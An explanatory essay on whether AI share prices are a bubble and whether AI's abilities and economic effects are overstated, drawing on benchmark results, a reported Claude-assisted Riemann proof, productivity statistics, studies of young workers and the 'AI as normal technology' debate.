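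This argument can justify almost any price, because nobody can measure the 10 percent. The gains might also go to customers instead of shareholders. Furman offers the argument as a reason for humility. He called Tesla's shares a bubble in April 2017, and they have since risen about 2,000 percent.

Only the companies' earnings over the following decade or so could show whether prices had been too high, as they did for Britain's railways of the 1830s.

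A crash would reveal more about financing, including who had lent to the data centres, whether cloud companies could get out of their leases, and how many of the promised purchases were firm. In one IMF scenario, a reversal of AI investment lowers world output by up to 0.4 percent by 2028. Losses could be larger if banks and insurers hold more of the debt than regulators realise.

A crash in AI shares would show little about the technology, because shares can crash while people use AI more than ever. Sales of new chips depend mainly on how fast demand for computing is growing. Suppose customers need 100 units of computing one year, 150 the next and 180 the year after. Cloud companies add 50 units and then 30, so chip orders fall 40 percent even though demand rose 20 percent. Orders to replace old chips would soften the fall.

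Progress in AI could also cause a crash. The IMF sees "growing evidence" that AI may need less investment than people expected, according to The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*. If engineers found a way to run the same models on a tenth of the chips, AI would become cheaper and probably more common, but many data centres would lose their value. Higher interest rates could bring shares down even if nothing about AI changed.

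Measurements of what customers do would be more informative than share prices. A few could settle much of the argument within about two years.

| Measurement | Sign of a bubble | Sign against one |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, about $100 billion in autumn 2026 | Well under $200 billion by autumn 2028 | About $325 billion by then, the path that Van Nieuwerburgh's 80 percent growth implies |
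| Model makers' sales minus computing costs | Still negative when they stop cutting prices to win customers | Positive and rising |
| Rent for five-year-old chips | Below the cost of running them | Well above it, even when new chips are plentiful |
| Share of AI purchases that suppliers fund | Rising | Falling, as outside customers pay for more |

Rental prices for old chips would show how long the chips stay useful, and the share of demand that suppliers fund would show how far circular financing inflates it. The first two rows matter most, because the industry ultimately depends on customers who pay more for AI than it costs to provide. If many of those customers left because the products didn't help them, that would be evidence against the technology as well as the share prices.

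A cut in spending is likely to come before these results are known. In Bank of America's November 2026 survey, 52 percent of fund managers expected at least one of the largest cloud companies to announce a cut within six months. Nvidia's shares would probably fall on the news. Whether the cut was bad news about AI would depend on the reason. A company may cut spending because customers are leaving, because lenders want higher interest, or because it has learned to do the same work with fewer chips.

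## Whether AI's abilities and effects are overstated

Whatever AI shares are worth, three claims about the technology need separate evidence: that AI can do certain things, that the economy will absorb it quickly, and that its effects will exceed those of electricity or the internet. The evidence for the first is by far the strongest.

### How fast the tests fell

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a test that puts an AI model into a simple video game on a grid of coloured squares. The model gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so knowledge from the internet should be little help. People with no training can solve all of the games.

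The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains how the test was scored at launch. A model got full marks for a level if it used no more actions than a good first-time human player. Otherwise, its score was the square of the human's number of actions divided by the model's, so a model that took 100 actions where the person took 10 got 1 percent. No leading model reached 1 percent in March 2026, but a very low score could mean wasteful play as well as failure.

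FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. The table shows how scores on the two tests rose.

| Test | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
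| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | Best model at launch | About 5% |
| | October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% |
| | March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% |

The July score for ARC-AGI-3 comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The November score comes from ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Mowshowitz reported elsewhere that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher, at 79 percent. Epoch AI published the middle two mathematics scores in *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The technology site QbitAI reported the last mathematics score, which is from a revised version of the test.

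OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has the solutions to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems, which might have given its models an unfair advantage. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of those 28 and 55 percent of the 20 that Epoch AI had kept back. If the model had simply memorised answers, it should have done better on the 28.

ARC-AGI-3 scores depend heavily on what the model can retain between moves. In the standard setup, it carries forward only the notes it writes. ARC Prize also runs a version in which the model keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations with its maker's tools. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, these changes raised Astra's best score from 62.7 to 99.9 percent. The standard setup is better for comparing models with each other, but the second version is arguably fairer for comparing them with people,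 who also remember what they were just thinking.

With its memory intact, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 percent of levels. The test's designers had expected AI to keep needing many more actions than people even after it could solve the games, but that expectation proved wrong in less than six months. They still don't consider the result proof of human-level general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks.

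### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 the mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed a rule about a function that describes how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers, and nobody could prove it for 167 years. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had worked out with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent experts confirmed it the next day. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, mathematicians had used AI to solve hundreds of other long-standing problems since September.

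Alpöge chose the direction and Claude did much of the rest. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that some of Claude's advances used mathematics that Alpöge had not fully mastered, which bears on claims that AI can invent. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* notes that the mathematician Terence Tao said in March that a proof would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields.

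It is still unclear whether Claude supplied one, because no person fully understands the proof yet. When researchers analyzed OpenAI's October proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, they found many familiar ideas that nobody had managed to combine. The mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo has also written a 900-page draft proof without AI, and others are still checking it. If it is correct, humans were able to solve the problem too.

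### Mistakes on easy questions

The same models still make mistakes that a child might not. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of a question. They could solve every group of related questions at least some of the time, so the failures were mostly lapses rather than a complete lack of ability. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and giving the models longer to reason helped much less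 with visual perception than with text.

The exam exaggerates how often AI fails on easy questions because the researchers included only questions that at least one of five models got wrong in May and June 2026. But these lapses matter in long tasks. If a model gets each step of a 20-step job right 97 percent of the time and nobody checks its work, it finishes without an error only 54 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, it would do so 98 percent of the time.

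### Whether success in mathematics carries over

In *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepts that the mathematical results are impressive but accuses enthusiasts of the fallacy of composition (assuming that what is true of a part is true of the whole). He argues that mathematics and coding differ from fields such as military strategy because a computer can check the answers, so a company can generate endless practice problems and train a model on the ones it gets right.

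Results elsewhere partly support him. In materials science, *FrontierMat* (2026) includes 129 problems that none of the general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra, could solve. Every, a company whose 30-person team reviewed GPT-6.2 Astra, called it a step back for writing. Mowshowitz reports that most users reacted negatively, finding the model brilliant at hard problems but poor at understanding what they wanted. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had more to do to make its models pleasant to work with.

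Other results count against Marcus. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts re-grade models' answers. They found that some tests were faulty and that models scored close to the maximum on the leading physics tests. A faulty answer key makes models look worse than they are. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that GPT-6 Astra, controlling a robot arm, led one robotics test for a time, ahead of models built to control robots.

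Marcus is therefore right that a proof in number theory doesn't show that AI can do everything, but AI's abilities have spread further beyond mathematics than his argument would suggest. Whether they are overstated now depends on which ability is claimed. It is fair to call the claim that AI can reliably do any job unsupervised overstated, but out of date to say the same of the claim that it can solve problems that defeat experts.

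### Why AI might spread slowly

The best-known argument that AI will be absorbed slowly is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They reject the idea that AI is like a separate species that will remake the world by itself.

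Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, separate four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, some people start using the products, and then everyone else changes how they work. In the slides' example, language models are the invention, an AI code editor is a product, and the early adopters are people who use AI to write simple apps. A better model speeds up the first stage, but companies still have to build useful products with it and customers still have to change their habits.

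A good model can also make a bad product. The original essay gives the example of software meant to warn American hospitals of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in its maker's tests, but in use it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Kapoor and Narayanan have since co-written a paper that, according to Berkman Klein Center (2026), recommends measuring an AI agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind.

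In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says AI's effects may be as large as those of electricity or the industrial revolutions but will take decades. The most recent version of the argument is in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 10, 2026), in which Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a new research organisation. They call AI a transformative general-purpose technology and say the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than progress in abilities will. They contrast this with the view of many AI company heads, who expect a century of progress within a few years.

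They wrote this after AI had beaten the two tests in the table. Those results don't contradict the argument, which is about absorption. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had already warned readers in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* not to adopt the view just because OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed them, and by the same logic an impressive model is no reason to abandon it.

The argument's main weakness is its assumption that AI is a tool organisations must rearrange themselves around. A company doesn't redesign its offices when it hires an employee, and if an AI agent can use the same software and read the same instructions, much of the delay could disappear. OpenAI advertises Astra as able to do anything a person can do on a computer. But an employer can't hold an agent responsible for mistakes as it can an employee, and a manager who has to check all of an agent's work saves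 less time. Gartner's 2026 survey on agents showed that most organisations have held back so far.

### What delayed the gains from electricity

People who expect the economy to absorb AI slowly often cite American factories, which took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity. The economist Paul David explained the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached about half around 1920.

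In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft near the ceiling, and belts ran from the shaft to each machine. Owners had to put machines where the belts could reach them, often on several floors, and keep the whole shaft turning even if only one machine was in use. The first owners to electrify mostly replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else.

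The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, stop one without stopping the others, and use lighter single-storey buildings. But that required new factories and engineers who knew how to design them, and an owner whose steam-powered factory still worked had little reason to tear it down. In the 1920s, productivity in American manufacturing grew by more than 5 percent a year. David attributes about half of the acceleration to the spread of electric motors.

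A company that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else is doing roughly what those first owners did, so part of the cause of the delay is present today. But companies can reorganise office work without demolishing a building, and AI can write much of the new software they need. These differences suggest a shorter delay, though nobody can say how much shorter.

People can also use the example of electricity to excuse any new technology's weak productivity statistics. Electricity had no visible effect on national productivity in 1886, four years after Edison's station opened, but the same was true early on of many inventions that never had an effect. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, is now just over four years old. Anyone who explains weak statistics by pointing to electricity should say when they expect the gains to appear.

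### What the productivity figures show

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in businesses outside farming was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That growth rate was at the low end of the range for the previous two years and about the same as the average since 1947. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI has already transformed the economy.

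A modest effect of AI could be hard to detect in productivity statistics. If AI made a tenth of all work 10 percent more productive over two years, output per hour would rise by about 1 percent, or half a percentage point a year. Productivity growth often changes by more than that for other reasons.

Software offers better evidence because programmers adopted AI early and much of their work leaves a public record. In research MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads.

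At the top of that range, programmers' activity rose from 100 units to 280 while releases rose from 100 to 130, so each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before. Some of the extra code may have gone into better products, or into programs people wrote for themselves and never released. But people still have to decide what to build, test it and find customers, so faster coding alone doesn't produce many more products. The gap between coding activity and releases supports Narayanan and Kapoor's account, although a 30 percent increase in releases is a large effect for such a new technology.

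### The report that 95 percent of pilots failed

Sceptics often cite a figure from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report by the NANDA project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The report found that 95 percent of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. Between January and June 2025, the researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior managers at four industry conferences.

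A quarter of the organisations that piloted an AI tool built for a specific task succeeded, according to figures in the report that newspapers widely cited as showing that 95 percent of company pilots had failed. Of all the organisations in the report, 60 percent had looked into such a tool, 20 percent had run a pilot and 5 percent had put one into successful use. The remaining 95 percent therefore includes the 80 percent that had never run a pilot.

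The researchers also set a demanding and rather subjective standard, counting a tool as successful only if users or executives described a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. A project that saved each employee an hour a week might not have qualified, and some projects had had little time to show results. Managers at four conferences are also not a representative sample of businesses.

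General-purpose chatbots did much better, with about 40 percent of organisations putting them into use. Employees at more than 90 percent of the companies reported using their own AI tools for work, so managers may not have seen some of the benefits. The NANDA project also develops ways to connect AI agents, and the report recommended such systems, so its researchers had a reason to stress the failings of existing products.

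The report is fair evidence that large companies found it hard to turn AI into profit in early 2025. It did not test what AI could do, and it does not cover the much stronger models of late 2026.

### Young workers

If AI is replacing people, the effect might appear first among young workers, because their tasks are often simpler and companies can stop hiring them without laying anyone off. Studies published in 2026 have conflicting results on whether this is happening.

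| Study | Place | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August) | United States | Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers |
| Banque de France (October) | France | Permanent hiring of young people fell more in exposed occupations after late 2022, with no clear fall in total employment |
| Statistics Canada (November) | Canada | No broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring |

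The American figure compares groups, so it doesn't mean that 19 percent of these young people lost their jobs. If employment fell from 100 to 89 in exposed jobs and rose from 100 to 110 in the comparison group, the gap would be 19 percent. The researchers found no widespread displacement of workers.

The Canadian study found that hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. A weak economy could explain that, since companies usually cut hiring before they cut staff. A weak economy less easily explains why exposed occupations did worse than others in France and the United States. But exposed jobs differ in other ways too. Many are in technology companies, which hired heavily during the pandemic and then stopped.

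Most likely, AI has made it somewhat harder for young people to enter certain occupations but has had little effect on total employment so far. People who feared that machines would take jobs have often been right about particular trades but wrong about employment as a whole. The current pattern is consistent with a repeat of that history, but also with the early stage of something worse.

### The argument that AI differs in kind

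Nobody can yet measure whether AI's effects will exceed those of electricity or the internet, so the case rests on an argument:

1. Earlier technologies did physical work, or handled information in ways that people had worked out beforehand. They left most thinking and inventing to people.
2. AI can do much of this thinking and inventing, or soon will.
3. The limited supply of people who can think and invent was one of the main limits on growth.
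4. So AI could remove a limit that applied to every earlier technology, and its effects could be larger.

The first premise is roughly true. Computers took over a great deal of calculation, but a person had to decide what to calculate and how. The recent mathematical results support the second premise for problems whose answers a computer can check, and Marcus's objection applies to other problems.

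*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, gives the third premise some support. It treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the progress each one produces. In the United States, progress per researcher had halved about every 13 years, so the country had to double its number of researchers that often to keep growing at the same rate.

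Suppose AI raised the amount of research tenfold over those 13 years. Progress per researcher would halve, so growth would be five times as fast, rising from 1.5 percent a year to 7.5 percent. A richer economy could then buy more computers and run more AI researchers. The number of human researchers doesn't grow with wealth in this way, because people in richer countries tend to have fewer children. But the calculation overstates growth, since faster research would also use up the easier ideas sooner.

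### Physical limits, institutions and demand

Many improvements depend on steps that thinking can't speed up much. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, two to find a promising molecule and eight for trials, factories and approval. Even if AI found the molecule instantly, the drug would still take eight years. AI might save more time by choosing molecules that are less likely to fail in trials, but the trials would still have to run long enough to show whether patients get better.

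Robots would ease this limit, but only if they can work quickly and cheaply. Astra surprised researchers with its skill with robot arms, but it has to stop for seconds at a time to plan its next movement. One of the researchers told Understanding Robots that it was not very useful at present.

Institutions impose other limits. Hospitals need permission to use new treatments, lawyers need licences, and companies want to know who will pay when an AI system makes a costly mistake. These rules can change, and competition gives companies and countries a reason to change them, but legislatures and courts don't work faster when AI models improve.

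Demand may matter more than either. Suppose people spend $50 of every $100 on things that AI then makes ten times cheaper, and the other $50 on things it can't make cheaper, such as land or care from another person. If they buy twice as much of the cheaper things, they spend only $10 on them and have $90 left for the rest. Further improvements in the things AI makes cheaper then add little to growth, because those things account for only a tenth of spending.

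These objections give good reason to doubt that economic growth will keep pace with AI's test scores, but none of them shows that AI's effects will be smaller than electricity's. Factories, regulations and customers were also slow to adapt to electricity, and it transformed the economy anyway. How much the objections matter depends on how many tasks AI remains unable to do, which its current weaknesses are not enough to determine.

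### AI that does AI research

Progress could speed up sharply if AI improved itself, because each better model would help to build the next. OpenAI said in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra was its first released model to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety rules, "High" meant that a model helped about as much as a capable mid-career engineer assisting each of the company's researchers.

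In August 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor concluded from two case studies that AI agents couldn't yet do open-ended AI research, according to their list of essays, *At a glance*. Two case studies are limited evidence, and stronger models have appeared since. GPT-6.2 Astra later set a record on a test of "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments. But Mowshowitz warns that the test may measure something narrower and that some of its contents may have leaked.

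The mathematical results may also be relevant. Understanding AI says that proving the Riemann hypothesis seems similar to the mathematical optimisation used to improve models, but that nobody knows whether one leads to the other.

Even AI systems that were very good at research would need computers to run their experiments. Suppose AI did 80 percent of the work in AI research a hundred times faster, while the other 20 percent, mostly waiting for large experiments to finish, took as long as before. A project that used to take 100 days would take 20.8, so progress would be about 4.8 times as fast. That would be an enormous change, but far less than a hundredfold. People disagree largely about how much of the work can't be sped up, and whether AI can find ways to do without it.

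### What to watch until 2030

Most of these disputes will be easier to judge within a few years. The thresholds in the table are judgement calls, but they are specific enough that evidence could show them to be wrong.

| Measure | What would favour the normal-technology view | What would favour the view that AI is exceptional |
|---|---|---|
| US output per hour | Growth stays between 1 and 3 percent a year | Growth of at least 4 percent a year for three years, without a recession just before |
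| Software | Coding keeps growing much faster than releases and downloads | Releases and downloads catch up |
| Reliability | Companies still need people to check most of what agents do | Companies leave agents to run whole departments, and insurers cover the mistakes at ordinary prices |
| AI research | People still choose the projects, and progress stays close to its recent trend | Models choose and run the projects, and progress becomes several times faster |
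| Employment | Young people find other work, and employers hire people for the new tasks that AI creates | Employment falls at all ages in exposed jobs, and AI takes over the new tasks too |

The 4 percent threshold is higher than any growth rate sustained after the earlier technologies. According to the economist Robert Gordon, US output per hour grew by about 2.8 percent a year between 1920 and 1970, when electricity and the car were transforming the country. It grew by about 3 percent a year in the decade after 1995, as businesses adopted the internet.

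Slow growth until 2030 would be strong evidence against the prediction of a century of progress within a few years. It would be little evidence against the prediction that AI will overtake electricity by the 2050s, because electricity's effects were slow to arrive too. Three years of growth above 4 percent would be more informative, since Narayanan and Kapoor's account implies that this shouldn't happen so soon.
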